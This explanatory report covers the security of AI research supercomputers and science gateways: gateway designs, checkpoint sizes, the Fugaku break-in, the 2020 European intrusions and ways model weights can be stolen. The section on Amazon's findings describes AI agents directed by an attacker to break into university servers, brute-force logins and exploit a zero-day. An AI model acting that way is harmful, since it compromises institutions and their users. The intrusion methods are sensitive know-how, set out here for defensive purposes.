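# Protecting AI research infrastructure and trained models from theft, deletion and misuse in supercomputing gateways

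## What is a supercomputing gateway, and what AI work lies behind it?

A science gateway is a web portal or service through which researchers use a supercomputer, its software and its data without logging in directly. For example, a biologist who has never typed a command on a supercomputer can upload a file in a browser, pick a method from a menu and collect the result the next day. A computing centre, which is a university or laboratory organisation, runs the supercomputer for many outside users.

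Hazlewood and Woitaszek (2011), in *Securing science gateways*, recount that gateways began to appear on US national research machines in the early 2000s. By the time they wrote, one American network supported twenty-five of them. Most of the work was simulation and data analysis. The same kind of machine now also trains AI models, so a break-in can do more damage, because a trained model is small enough to copy and can take months of machine time to replace.

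### The parts of the machine

*High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, divides a supercomputer into four zones: access, computing, storage and management.

Only the access zone connects directly to outside networks. It holds the login nodes, which are shared machines that users connect to before sending work to the rest of the supercomputer. Many people work on a login node at once, and one user can often see the commands another runs. The access zone also holds data transfer nodes for moving large files and, on many systems now, web portal nodes where gateways run.

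Compute nodes run the programs. Each resembles an ordinary server, with processors, memory and a network card, and a supercomputer may have a few of them or tens of thousands. The most important part for AI is the GPU, a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Alps, the supercomputer at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), has 10,752 GPUs, four to a node, and a fast network connects them so that thousands can work on one problem.

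All nodes share a parallel file system, which holds users' data and models. Guo and colleagues describe it as temporary "scratch" storage that slows down as it fills, so some centres delete files once they reach a certain age. Users have to move whatever they want to keep to slower storage, which holds it for years, or to an archive, which holds it for decades. By default, the centre often backs up no user data. The operating system of each connected node, rather than the file system itself, usually determines who may read which files, so a rogue machine that managed to attach itself to the file system would control every file.

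The management network is the internal network from which staff administer the supercomputer. Its servers hold the system logs and the software that every node starts from. They also run the scheduler, such as Slurm, which queues users' jobs and assigns them to processors. Ordinary users can send requests to the scheduler but cannot log in to these servers. Because the scheduler starts programs for every user, it has broad permissions, which an intruder who took it over would gain.

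### Kinds of gateway

*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) defines a science gateway as a way for a community to use computation, data and the tools of its field through a browser. This definition covers some very different systems.

A domain portal serves one field with a few fixed programs. CIPRES, for instance, reconstructs evolutionary trees. Its users fill in a form and never deal with the supercomputer directly.

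Open OnDemand is software that a centre installs to let people use its supercomputer through a browser. Users work under their own accounts on the machine and can do much of what they could do from a login node.

Hosted notebooks feel even more like a personal computer. A Jupyter notebook is a document that combines code, results and text. A program called JupyterHub logs each user in and starts a private environment where they can run any code they like.

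Other services answer queries to a hosted model. *Evolving HPC services to enable ML workloads on HPE Cray EX* (Schuppli, Mujkanovic and colleagues, 2025) outlines a design for one on Alps. A chat page, OpenWebUI, runs on ordinary virtual machines, while Ollama, the program that operates the model, runs on GPU nodes hidden from the internet. Users receive answers without getting access to the model's files.

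In *Science Gateway Security Recommendations*, Basney and Welch rank a gateway that offers users one focused function as safer than one that offers a wide range. They also sort gateways by who manages the accounts and machines behind them. A "dedicated" gateway runs its own computers and sets its own rules. A "transparent" one, such as Open OnDemand, gives users a new interface to accounts they already have at the centre. A "tiered" one, such as CIPRES, enrols its own users and runs all their jobs under an account that belongs to the gateway. These portals may look identical in a browser, but the type of gateway determines whether the centre knows who its users are.

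### One training job, from browser to processors and back

Suppose a researcher wants to train a language model through a gateway that gives her an account of her own. The details vary between centres, but most of the steps in this example come from PegasusAI Studio, the gateway that Thareja and colleagues built, and from the Swiss training runs on Alps.

1. She opens the gateway and chooses her university from a list. The university checks her password and vouches for her to the gateway, an arrangement called federated identity. (Identity check.)
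2. The gateway starts a private session. PegasusAI Studio creates a home directory if she has none and writes into it a fresh access token, a digital pass that the scheduler will accept as hers. (File written, and the file is a credential.)
3. While she works, the gateway keeps checking. Under JupyterHub it tests every request, whether for a page or a terminal, and admits only the session's owner or an administrator. (Identity check, many times over.)
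4. She copies her training data to the parallel file system and writes a job script. A sample script from Alps is only a few lines long: it asks for 64 nodes with four tasks on each, names a software environment and starts the training program. (Files written.)
5. She submits the script. The scheduler checks which account it comes from and whether her project has any of its allocation left, the allocation being the amount of computing time granted to a project. (Identity check.)
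6. When enough nodes fall free, the scheduler starts the program on them under her account. Each node's operating system compares that account with the permissions on every file the program opens. (Identity check, by account number alone.)
7. The program reads the data, adjusts the model and at intervals saves a checkpoint, a saved state of the run from which it can resume. (Files written, large ones.) On Alps a job could last up to 48 hours. A few minutes before the limit the scheduler signalled the program to save once more and stop, and the next job, already in the queue, carried on from there.
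8. The finished model lands on the parallel file system. She fetches it through the gateway or a data transfer node, or moves it to longer-term storage before the clean-up reaches it. (Identity check on the way out, file written at the other end.)

She uses her password only once, at the start. Every later step relies on tokens and account numbers, so someone who copies the token from her home directory doesn't need the password.

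Thareja and colleagues have tested PegasusAI Studio's Open OnDemand version only on a small scale, with three test users on a three-node cluster. All 12 jobs of a test workflow finished under Slurm, but no production site had used this version when they wrote their paper. The JupyterHub version runs as a public gateway.

### The community account

Many domain portals break the chain at step 5 because the job reaches the scheduler under a community account, a single supercomputer account that a gateway uses to run all its users' jobs.

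The idea comes from TeraGrid, a network of supercomputers at eleven US sites that operated from 2004 to 2011 with funding from the National Science Foundation. TeraGrid's rules allowed one person per account, and everyone who wanted computing time went through its allocation process. In 2005 a group of its security specialists proposed that gateway users should not need accounts on the supercomputers. Five years later, three of them, Basney, Welch and Wilkins-Diehr, reported on how the plan had worked in *TeraGrid Science Gateway AAAA Model*.

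TeraGrid adopted community accounts mainly so that gateways could enrol people in whatever way suited their field and serve many more of them than the normal process would. TeraGrid also had less support to provide, because each gateway's developers took responsibility for security and accounting. The first version needed no new software. A user logged in to the gateway, typically with a username and password. The gateway then logged in to the supercomputer with its own digital certificate, and the supercomputer ran the job under the community account without receiving the user's identity. In return, each gateway had to keep a register of its users with contact details, record each user's consumption, and run only programs that its developers had supplied.

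TeraGrid revised the scheme because of two weaknesses. The National Science Foundation wanted to know how many people the machines served, and staff had to collect the figures by hand from each gateway. More seriously, if a thief obtained one user's login, the centre could not block that user alone. It could only block the whole gateway, which shut out all the other users too.

TeraGrid's answer was to have gateways attach a user identifier to each job. By May 2010, seven of the 16 active gateways had made the change and six more were working on it. The centre still had to rely on the gateway to identify the user correctly. As of that report, the sites had also not agreed on how tightly to restrict community accounts. Some used special software to limit what could run, while others judged the risk minimal and set no technical limits.

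This arrangement continued after TeraGrid ended. ACCESS, the American programme that now does the same job, states on its *Science Gateways* page that most of its service providers support community accounts. Its instructions to operators, *Request Science Gateway Community Accounts*, tie each account to a single gateway. The operating system on a compute node therefore treats all of that gateway's users as the same user and will not stop one from reading another's files. Unless the centre adds further protection, only the gateway's own code separates them.

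### What there is to steal, lose or misuse

Basney and Welch list three concerns for any gateway: the confidentiality of unpublished research data, the integrity of results and the availability of the service. These also apply to AI work, along with a fourth concern, unauthorised use. Which matters most depends on the asset.

| Asset | Where the main harm lies | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Disclosure before publication; alteration at any time | A copy gives the thief the trained model, and an altered model can look normal |
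| Checkpoints | Loss | Without one, an interrupted run starts again from nothing |
| Training data | Disclosure if personal or confidential; alteration | Planted errors can pass into every model trained on the data |
| Code | Alteration | It runs with the rights of whoever starts it |
| Stored credentials | Unauthorised use | A key opens whatever its owner may open |
| Allocation | Unauthorised use | Nobody can hand back computing time once a job has consumed it |

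A model consists of its code and its weights, which are the numbers learned in training. A checkpoint also contains the weights, so anyone who steals one from late in training has more or less stolen the finished model.

A centre that loses training data collected from the public internet may never be able to assemble the same dataset again. Schuppli and colleagues give the example of Coyo, a well-known collection of training images that exists as a list of web addresses. Many of the images at those addresses have since disappeared. In other lists of this kind, some addresses now lead to malware.

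Code is usually the easiest asset to replace, because developers tend to keep copies elsewhere. Credentials are small and easy to forget. They include access tokens in home directories, SSH keys (files that prove a user's identity when logging in to a remote machine), and the gateway's own certificate. The certificate behind a community account is probably the most valuable of these, because whoever holds it can act for every user of the gateway.

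### How large a model and a checkpoint are

Developers commonly store each weight as a 16-bit number, which takes 2 bytes. A model with 70 billion weights, or parameters, therefore needs

70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 GB.

That would fit on a good laptop. A checkpoint is a different matter, because resuming a run takes more than the weights. Large models usually train in "mixed precision": the GPUs calculate with 2-byte numbers, which is fast, while the program keeps a more exact 4-byte master copy of every weight to keep the arithmetic stable. The program that decides how far to move each weight, the optimiser, has a memory of its own. Adam, the usual choice, stores two running averages for every weight, one of recent corrections and one of their squares, at 4 bytes each. Altogether:

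2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 14 bytes per parameter

70 billion × 14 bytes = 980 GB.

*FastPersist* (Wang, Ruwase and colleagues, 2024), a Microsoft study of how to save checkpoints faster, gives the same rule of 14 bytes per parameter. Its smallest test model fits the rule, with 0.7 billion parameters and a 10 GB checkpoint. *LLMTailor* (2026) puts a checkpoint at no less than seven times the size of the 16-bit model, which is also at least 14 bytes per parameter.

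A figure of 16 bytes, which dates back to *ZeRO* (2019) and still appears in *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026), describes the memory used while training runs. The extra 2 bytes hold the gradients, the corrections for the current step. A checkpoint can leave these out because the program computes new ones at every step. Leaving out the optimiser's averages as well would save far more space, but according to *LLMTailor*, training can then resume with large spikes or noisy updates.

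So a thief needs only 140 GB to use the model, while the team needs 980 GB to continue training it. A long training run also saves many checkpoints. A hundred of them at 980 GB each would fill 98 TB, about a thousandth of the main disk system on Alps.

### Apertus

Apertus is a family of open language models that the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the national centre CSCS trained on Alps. The larger of its two sizes has 70 billion parameters, so at 2 bytes per parameter its weights take up the 140 GB calculated above. The rule for checkpoints does not apply to Apertus because its training used a different optimiser, AdEMAMix.

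Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that the main run of the larger model used about 6 million GPU hours. The run processed 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) on between 2,048 and 4,096 GPUs over several months. They call the figure an underestimate because it omits failures, downtime and the time spent loading weights. They estimate that, with everything set up, the training would realistically take about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, including overheads. That is 8.8 million GPU hours, or well over a third of Alps for three months, and is the better guide to the computing time needed to replace the model.

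The team saved a checkpoint every 250 steps to balance the few seconds that saving takes against a hardware failure every few hours. At full scale, a step covered 16.8 million tokens and each GPU processed 723 tokens a second, so a step took a little under six seconds and checkpoints were roughly 24 minutes apart. An ordinary crash would lose half of that interval on average, or about 800 GPU hours. Near the end of the run, deleting every checkpoint would have lost several thousand times as much.

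Theft is a lesser concern here. The team published the weights, code, data preparation scripts and even intermediate checkpoints under permissive licences, so a thief would have gained only a head start. Before release, the dangers were loss and tampering. A deletion could have wiped out months of computing on a national machine, and a hidden change to the weights would have reached everyone who downloaded them. Publication reduced the risk of loss, since copies now exist far from Alps.

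A hospital group that trained the published weights further on patient records would have to rank the harms differently. It could download the original weights again in an afternoon, but its own version might reveal something about the patients, so it would have to keep that version from being stolen or leaked.

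## Who has broken into research supercomputers, and how?

Three publicly known cases show most clearly how intruders get into research computers: a break-in at the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku in November 2026, a wave of break-ins at European centres in 2020, and an attack on universities in East Asia that Amazon described in November 2026. The attack on the universities did not involve a supercomputer, but the intruders got in through a web service, similar to a science gateway, that researchers use to train AI models.

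### Fugaku: in through a status page

Fugaku is a supercomputer in Kobe, at the computing centre of RIKEN, a government-backed research institute. RIKEN developed it with Fujitsu and opened it fully in March 2021, according to Xinhua's *Unauthorized access detected on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer* (2026). Fugaku mainly runs large scientific simulations. RIKYU, a newer machine nearby, is for AI and has 1,600 GPUs across 400 nodes (RIKEN, 2026). RIKYU had been in regular service for less than four weeks when the intruders got in.

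RIKEN published its first notice about the break-in on 16 November. The most detailed account of that notice is *スパコン「富岳」に不正アクセス、運用を停止 利用者4597人の情報や外部接続の鍵が流出の恐れ* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The intruders started from a public web page that displayed Fugaku's operating status. From there they reached the internal operations network, took control of several servers and installed malware on some of them. RIKEN has promised to deal with "the software vulnerability that was exploited" but has not named the software.

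A public status page can give intruders a way into a supercomputer even though it holds no secrets. Its figures usually come from the scheduler or the monitoring servers on the management network, so the web server behind the page needs a link to the inside. If that link can carry more than figures, anyone who takes over the web server can use it to get in. RIKEN has not explained how the intruders got from the page to the network at Fugaku, but it has made separating public services from the management network a condition for switching the machine back on.

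| Time in Japan | Event | Hours since confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 November | Intruders enter, by RIKEN's later findings | |
| 12 November | RIKEN and its maintenance contractor notice suspicious traffic and start to investigate | |
| 13 November, 16:33 | RIKEN confirms the break-in | 0 |
| 13 November, 20:59 | It reports to the education and science ministry | 4 |
| 13 November, 22:07 | It isolates the system that the intruders used | 6 |
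| 14 November, 04:30 | It halts Fugaku's service and cuts off outside access | 12 |
| 14 November, 20:20 | It replaces the administrators' keys | 28 |
| 15 November, 10:51 | It informs partner institutions | 42 |
| 15 November, 16:18 | It emails all users, stops all jobs and cancels every user's login key | 48 |
| 16 November, 17:55 | It reports to the data protection authority | 73 |

The intruders had roughly two days before anyone noticed unusual traffic, and another day before RIKEN was sure of the intrusion. RIKEN's summary dates the unauthorised access to 12 November, but its findings put it between 10 and 13 November, so 10 November is the safer date to use.

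It is hard to judge from outside whether twelve hours from confirmation to shutdown was too long, because stopping a national machine interrupts thousands of people's work and staff may want to collect evidence first. The later steps are easier to criticise, since jobs already running or queued apparently stayed on the machine for another day and a half after RIKEN cut off outside access. The partner institutions, where stolen keys might work, heard nothing until 42 hours after confirmation. An outside contractor maintains the operations systems, and RIKEN now plans to change how it divides work with the contractor so that they can respond faster in an emergency.

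Yoshihiro Seki, the minister responsible for science, told reporters on 17 November that the intruders had taken a key giving administrator access to Fugaku's servers, and that RIKEN had discovered this on 14 November (日本時事新聞, *富岳不正アクセス、住所や電話番号も漏えい前提に 理研が第2報、外部接続の鍵430件*, 2026). What the intruders did with the key is not public. Seki added that RIKEN had identified the web page as the way in only on 15 November. RIKEN had isolated a system on 13 November, so its staff may have cut off the right server before they understood how the intruders had reached it.

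### What RIKEN found and what it assumes

RIKEN went through its logs again, partly with AI, and issued the second notice on 20 November. The losses were worse than it had first reported.

| Material | What RIKEN found | How RIKEN treats it |
|---|---|---|
| Records of 4,222 Fugaku users | Signs that the intruders accessed names, email addresses, user IDs, postal addresses, affiliations, phone numbers and records of identity checks | As leaked, with no known misuse |
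| Records of up to 375 RIKYU users | Names and email addresses taken, or possibly taken | No change in the second notice |
| Credentials for outside systems | Signs that someone collected and moved 430 of them, and used some to contact other systems | As leaked, with no other known misuse |
| Research files | Files in users' home directories taken, or possibly taken | No concrete sign that research results leaked, and no update in the second notice |

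The records of identity checks contain only the type of document each person showed, and RIKEN has found no sign that copies of the documents leaked. The collection of such records had moved further online in the year before. Under rules that RIKEN (2025) announced, every participant in a Fugaku project completes online some of the steps that the project's representative used to handle on paper.

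The 430 credentials are mainly a danger to other institutions. SSH keys come in pairs. A user keeps the private half in a file, and the machine she wants to reach stores the matching public half. The machine lets her in when her computer proves that it holds the private half. On 15 November RIKEN cancelled the public halves that had let its users into Fugaku. But the private keys the intruders collected belong to other pairs, which open supercomputers and cloud services elsewhere, and RIKEN cannot cancel those. Someone has to delete the public halves stored on those systems, so RIKEN has been contacting the affected users one by one to ask them to do it.

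A passphrase encrypts the file that holds a private key. Of the 430 keys, 233 (54%) had no passphrase, so anyone with a copy could have used them immediately. The other 197 are safer, but a thief can keep guessing the passphrase on their own computer, where no server can block them after failed attempts. RIKEN has confirmed that the intruders tried some of the credentials on other systems, but it has not named those systems or disclosed whether any attempt succeeded.

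RIKEN reported traces of someone collecting and moving the keys, and decided to act as though they had leaked. GameBusiness.jp's *「富岳」不正アクセス、他機関につながる秘密鍵430件に持ち出しの痕跡* (2026) stayed fairly close to this, reporting traces of removal. ServerNews' *Из систем суперкомпьютера Fugaku украдены сотни закрытых ключей* (2026), which drew on HPCwire's reprint of the notice, went further and reported outright theft. For a user with a key on Fugaku, replacing it makes sense either way, because it takes a few minutes and a stolen key left in place could force another centre to shut down as well.

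RIKEN has been much less definite about research data. Neither notice, as 日本時事新聞 reports them, mentions stolen weights or training data from either machine. This is only mildly reassuring, because an administrator can normally read any user's files, and an intruder with the same rights can often erase the traces afterwards. RIKEN might therefore find "no concrete sign of a leak" even if the intruders had copied files.

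RIKYU's role in the incident appears small on present evidence. Its users lost data because their records were in the same login system as those of Fugaku's users. No published finding shows that the intruders reached RIKYU's own nodes. But 日本時事新聞 points out that the first notice did not make clear whether RIKEN had taken RIKYU offline, so the public cannot tell how worried its operators were.

RIKEN had some warning. On 5 November, five days before the first entry, Japan's National Cybersecurity Office told organisations that attackers seemed to be searching public websites on a large scale for ways in, very likely with the help of AI. It asked them to review what they exposed to the internet and keep it to a minimum. JETRO's procurement notice *Update of security-related systems (such as operating systems) of the supercomputer Fugaku* (2026) shows that RIKEN had also been buying the update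 since at least April. It is not known whether the update covered the software behind the status page.

The investigation continues. RIKEN has briefed the police in two prefectures and promised a committee of inquiry with outside experts. It will rebuild the affected servers before reopening Fugaku, and as of 20 November it had set no reopening date. A 2 December copy of RIKEN's *News & Announcements* page lists no third notice.

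### Europe in 2020: from centre to centre with stolen keys

Events in Europe six years earlier show the danger in those 430 keys. On 11 May 2020 the University of Edinburgh closed access to ARCHER, then Britain's national research supercomputer, after someone had exploited its login nodes. The same day, the organisation that coordinates supercomputing in the German state of Baden-Württemberg shut five machines. Centres in Garching, Jülich and Dresden followed within the week, and CSCS, the Swiss centre that now runs Alps, closed its systems to outside users on 16 May.

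EGI, a federation of European research computing centres, published warnings about two sets of intrusions, with victims in Europe, North America and China. It did not establish that the same people were behind both. In one set, the intruders mined Monero, a cryptocurrency that can be mined profitably on ordinary processors if someone else pays for the electricity. At one or more sites, they ran the mining program only at night, when fewer people would notice. EGI said the purpose of the other set was unknown.

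In both sets the intruders moved from one centre to the next by logging in with stolen SSH credentials. This works because researchers usually use more than one machine. A physicist may have accounts at her university, a national centre and a partner's centre abroad, and she may keep a private key on the first machine so that she can copy files to the second. Her home directory often contains a list of the machines she has connected to. An intruder who gets administrator rights on a shared login node can collect any private keys its users keep there and get a fair idea of where each key works.

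The intruders could also collect passwords. Some centres found a tampered SSH program on their machines, and such a program can record what users type when they connect to other systems. Other centres found no tampered program, and EGI could not fully explain how the intruders had obtained all the credentials. Cado Security found that the hijacked logins belonged to people at universities in Canada, China and Poland, which gives little clue to where the intruders themselves were.

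The centres responded much as RIKEN later did, closing their machines and requiring all users to get new credentials. ARCHER permanently disabled the old passwords and keys. The shutdowns came early in the Covid-19 pandemic, and the press speculated that spies were after medical research, but the centres published no evidence that results had been stolen.

### AI agents at a university server

On 10 September 2026, Amazon's security researchers found a server that its operator had left open to the internet without a password. It was running Cairn, a free program that directs AI agents in testing computers for weaknesses, and it held the operator's instructions and a history of what the agents had done. Amazon could therefore read the attackers' own records, whereas most intrusion reports rely on traces left on the victim's systems.

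AWS, Amazon's cloud business, published the findings in November under the title *Chinese-nexus actor's Cairn AI agents found a zero-day on their own*. A zero-day is a flaw still unknown to the software's makers, so no fix exists. The campaign targeted universities in East Asia, outside mainland China, and lasted about 48 hours. Reed (2026), in *SecBlog Weekly 013*, dates its start to 8 September.

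The operator supplied a list of network addresses and a goal, "obtain shell access", meaning the ability to run commands on a machine, and the agents chose the methods. Most of what they tried failed. Greig (2026), in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day*, describes one attempt in which they took 148 actions over 16 hours without success. In another, they spent more than six hours trying over 30,000 login combinations based on 80 real usernames, and none worked.

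They succeeded against MONAI Label, an open-source server on which research teams label medical scans and train imaging models. The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) reports that the program did not properly check where it saved uploaded files, so an attacker could write files outside the intended folder. Login was also off by default, so anyone who could reach the server over the network could use the flaw. Amazon did not name the program, but the maintainers' security advisory did.

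The agents took about 11 minutes to go from mapping the program's functions to writing files on the server. They gained full control only later, in a separate session. Reed objects to a headline that treated the two as one event. The distinction matters to defenders because an alert could still have helped between the first suspicious file and the loss of the machine. However, many security teams take longer than 11 minutes to look at an alert, according to CJ Moses, who heads the Amazon security group behind the report.

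Amazon has high confidence that the flaw was a zero-day, because it could find no earlier fix, advisory or mention of it, but only moderate confidence that the operator had links to China. IANS's *AI agents linked to China exploited Medical Software Zero-Day* (2026) and The Hacker News cite instructions in Simplified Chinese, clocks set to China Standard Time and the choice of targets as evidence of those links. Language and clock settings are easy to fake, though an operator who did not expect anyone to read the records had little reason to fake them. Amazon did not name a group or claim that a government was responsible.

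Accounts differ on how many universities lost control of a server. Greig writes that the attacker used the flaw to breach a second university. The Hacker News reports that the operator gave the agents a connection into a second university's network, which ran the same software, and that Amazon believes but has not confirmed that the break-in there happened the same way. Full control is confirmed for only one server. Neither account mentions stolen scans or models.

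Amazon has a commercial interest in this story, because the same AWS blog promotes the company's own AI agent for finding weaknesses, which exploited 33 of 37 recently disclosed flaws in a test. But the maintainers of MONAI Label confirmed the flaw and corrected the source code on 19 October, so the central claim does not depend on Amazon's word.

Correcting the code did not protect people already running it, because on 21 November the newest version they could install was still one from 2024 that contained the flaw. Three days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had the flaw on its list and that the government had told its agencies to patch it. Research groups often install such tools themselves and may never read a security advisory. Until a fixed version appears, they can block outside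 access to the server and turn on its login.

### Who the attackers are and what they want

The motive is clearest for the cryptocurrency miners of 2020, who wanted processors. A supercomputer has more of them than almost any other target. Mining also raises electricity use and runs as jobs that nobody recognises, so administrators eventually notice it. Miners have little interest in the data on the machine, but the login keys they collect could be valuable to other people.

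Spies, by contrast, want unpublished results, models or personal data, and they benefit from staying unnoticed for as long as possible. Amazon's case may be espionage, judging by the choice of universities, but the only documented goal is access to the machines, which could serve nearly any purpose.

Some intruders may want access so they can sell it or use one centre to break into the next. The people who broke into Fugaku gathered credentials and tried some of them on outside systems within days, which fits this motive but also fits espionage. RIKEN has not publicly blamed anyone. Other intruders are extortionists, who encrypt or steal files and demand a ransom. A centre with few backups is an attractive target for them.

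The choice of tool no longer helps much in telling these people apart. Greig reports that the security firm Gambit Security documented a profit-seeking group using Cairn against online retailers, and that Google saw it in intrusions at American aerospace companies. Amazon later found it being used to target universities. A centre that finds traces of Cairn in its logs can therefore learn how the intruder works, but almost nothing about who the intruder is.

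Cheap agents also change which targets are worth attacking. A human intruder would probably have given up on a hard-to-breach university server long before the sixteenth hour. Small research groups running obscure programs used to get much of their protection from that obscurity, but they become worth attacking when the labour costs almost nothing.

### What the break-ins have in common

Fugaku's intruders got in through a web page of usage figures, and the Cairn agents through a web tool for drawing outlines on scans. Few people would have thought of either as a security risk. The targeted universities' login systems, an obvious target, withstood 30,000 guesses. On this evidence, a centre that concentrates on passwords and leaves its minor web pages to whoever set them up has its priorities wrong. Science gateways deserve the same suspicion because they too must connect to the supercomputer's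 internal systems to work.

Intrusions spread through reusable keys. A stolen SSH key can work for years, and the centre that accepts it cannot tell that a thief is using it. The 2020 attackers moved mainly by using keys, and Fugaku's intruders at least tried to do the same. Keys played no part in the break-in through MONAI Label, where the agents did not need an account.

Keys work across centres because the centres trust each other, and research depends on that trust. A country that has one machine like Fugaku wants people from every university to use it, and those people also have work on other machines. Fugaku is the core of a national network of shared computers called HPCI, so a weakness in Fugaku concerns institutions all over Japan. When RIKEN told its HPCI partners about the break-in, each had to work out which of its users also had a Fugaku account. A stolen key would still work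 even if a partner's own defences were excellent.

These three cases are too few to rank the causes, and they are not a fair sample, because each became public for a reason that has little to do with how common such break-ins are. RIKEN had to explain why a national supercomputer had stopped. The European centres had locked out thousands of researchers. Amazon learned of the Cairn campaign only because the operator had forgotten to set a password, and a more careful operator would have left no such record to find.

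Reporting rules also skew what the public learns about these attacks. Data protection law requires institutions to count the people whose data they lose, so the public knows that Fugaku's intruders accessed the records of 4,222 users. No comparable rule required RIKEN to count research files, and it has given no figure for them. Victims also have good reasons to withhold technical details while police are investigating or other sites remain vulnerable to the same attack. As a result, outsiders still cannot check which of Fugaku's safeguards failed and which were never in place. AWS declined to name the universities in its report or their country, so other researchers cannot examine what happened there.

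Model theft is the loss least likely to be discovered, because the original stays in place and every job keeps running. If the thief logged in with a valid key, the logs will look like those of a researcher downloading a large file, which researchers do every day. None of the public accounts of these three cases mentions stolen weights, but that is poor evidence that nobody has taken any.

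## How could a trained model or its training data be stolen?

Stealing a model means copying a few files. The thief has to gain read access to them and then move them out of the centre. Someone can also take something valuable without access to the files, by querying the trained model and studying its answers.

### What is worth stealing

Academic groups publish most of their models, so thieves may have little reason to steal one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research institute RAND, argues that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public. Apertus, for example, is public, so nobody needs to break into the Alps supercomputer to get it.

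Research computers hold many unpublished models and datasets. A model still in training is secret until its release, and a rival who copies it can save months of computing. Hospital groups may never be allowed to release the models they train on patient records. Other groups build models with a company's confidential data, or withhold a model because it could help someone do harm, for example in biology. Even when a model is public, its training data may be private.

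RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to steal the techniques and design choices that make AI systems better. Some of this know-how can be shared in a short conversation or seen at a glance on someone's screen, so file permissions do little to protect it.

A centre can easily find out which models need guarding by asking on the application form for computing time whether and when the project will publish its model.

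### Ways to reach the files

The easiest theft requires only an ordinary account on the same supercomputer. Alnasir (2026), in *Twelve quick tips for designing AI-driven HPC workflows*, warns that the default permissions on shared machines are "rarely sufficient" for sensitive work, because logs, checkpoints and intermediate files may reveal as much as the raw data. Researchers also loosen permissions, often to let a colleague fetch one file, and forget to tighten them again. A centre can make project directories private by default and regularly scan for files that everyone can read. Encrypting the disks does not prevent this kind of theft, because the system decrypts a file for anyone who has permission to read it.

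When a gateway's users share a community account, a thief may need only a gateway login. Anyone who can run their own code under that account, or get one of the gateway's programs to open the wrong file, may be able to read everyone's work. The remedy is to run each user's jobs in a separate space that hides other users' files.

A thief can use stolen keys, like those gathered at Fugaku, or stolen tokens to get in from anywhere if the centre accepts them without further proof. Multi-factor authentication stops a thief who has only the key, but not an intruder who already controls the login node and can take over a researcher's open session. Programs use tokens when nobody is present to confirm a login, so protection has to come from giving the tokens short lifetimes and narrow rights.

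An attacker may not need a stolen login to get into a Jupyter notebook that is open to the internet. Aqua Security, a security company, explains that people sometimes leave these notebooks online without a password, and that the built-in terminal then gives a visitor further access to the server. Attackers look for such notebooks. Gould (2025), in *Exposed Jupyter Notebooks Targeted to Deliver Cryptominer*, describes a cryptocurrency mining campaign that her team caught with a decoy notebook. Those attackers wanted computing power, but the same access would have let them read files.

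*Jupyter Notebook Attacks Taxonomy* (2024), which draws on work at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, sorts the threats to notebooks into ransomware, data exfiltration, misconfiguration and cryptocurrency mining. Misconfiguration gives attackers a way in and can lead to any of the other three. Notebooks attract attackers because they combine a terminal, a file browser and the ability to run any code with direct access to models and data. Defenders see little of what happens inside notebooks, because the traffic between browser and notebook is encrypted and uses a protocol that even Zeek, a leading network monitor, had trouble interpreting. Jupyter's own logs mostly covered usability and performance. The paper proposes logging users' commands with a recorder inside the kernel, the part of a notebook that runs the code. It describes its list of attacks as incomplete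 and preliminary and does not count how often each type occurs, so a centre can use the list as a checklist but not to rank the risks.

JupyterHub closes this route for the notebooks it starts by checking every request. The danger comes from notebooks that researchers start themselves. A centre can block direct connections to these notebooks and send all visitors through a proxy, a server between the browser and the notebook. *The SDSC Satellite Reverse Proxy Service for Launching Secure Jupyter Notebooks* (2025) presents a proxy that the San Diego Supercomputer Center built for this purpose.

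A thief can also exploit a flaw in the gateway's web software to get in without logging in, as the break-in through MONAI Label showed. The attacker must be able to reach the page and must know of a flaw that the centre has not fixed. Installing updates promptly stops most known attacks but not zero-day attacks, which exploit flaws that have no fix yet. To protect the models from zero-day attacks, the centre has to limit the web server's permissions so that an attacker who takes it over cannot read them. This practice, called least privilege, is difficult to apply to a gateway because the gateway has to fetch files for its users.

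An insider already has permission to read the files. At a university, this could be an unhappy employee or a student who has moved to a competing laboratory but whose account still works. The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a serious risk, but disagreed about how few people should have access to the weights. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. One way around the dispute is to let people use a model through an interface that returns answers but not the file. This suits colleagues who only want to run the model, but not those who are still changing it. For them, the centre can log access and close accounts on the day people leave.

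Finally, the thief can steal a copy stored elsewhere. Researchers have to move their files before scratch storage is cleared, and collaborators abroad want their own copies, so a valuable model soon exists in several places. The thief needs access to only the least protected copy. A project can reduce this risk by keeping a list of its copies, holding partners to the same rules and encrypting backups with a key that the backup site does not have. Deleting every spare copy would also make theft harder, but a single disk failure could then destroy the model.

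### How long copying takes

Network speeds are in bits per second, and a byte has eight bits. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model therefore come to

140 GB × 8 = 1,120 gigabits,

and dividing by the speed of the connection gives the time. The last column does the same for a dataset of one terabyte.

| Speed | 140 GB of weights | 1 TB of data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 112 seconds | 13 minutes |
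| 1 gigabit a second | 19 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 3 hours | 22 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 13 days | 3 months |

Real transfers take somewhat longer, but the order of magnitude is the same. On a fast research connection, a thief can finish copying the model before anyone reads the first alert.

Centres don't limit everyone's download speed because honest users would have to wait too long, as the last column shows. A limit that gave staff 13 days to catch the thief would make an honest user wait three months for a single terabyte. Alnasir mentions multi-terabyte inputs as an ordinary part of work on genomes, and centres build data transfer nodes so that people can move such files quickly. If heavy users were exempt, a thief could avoid the limit by stealing one of their accounts. An alarm for unusually large downloads could also miss the theft, because 140 GB is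 a small download by the standards of many projects.

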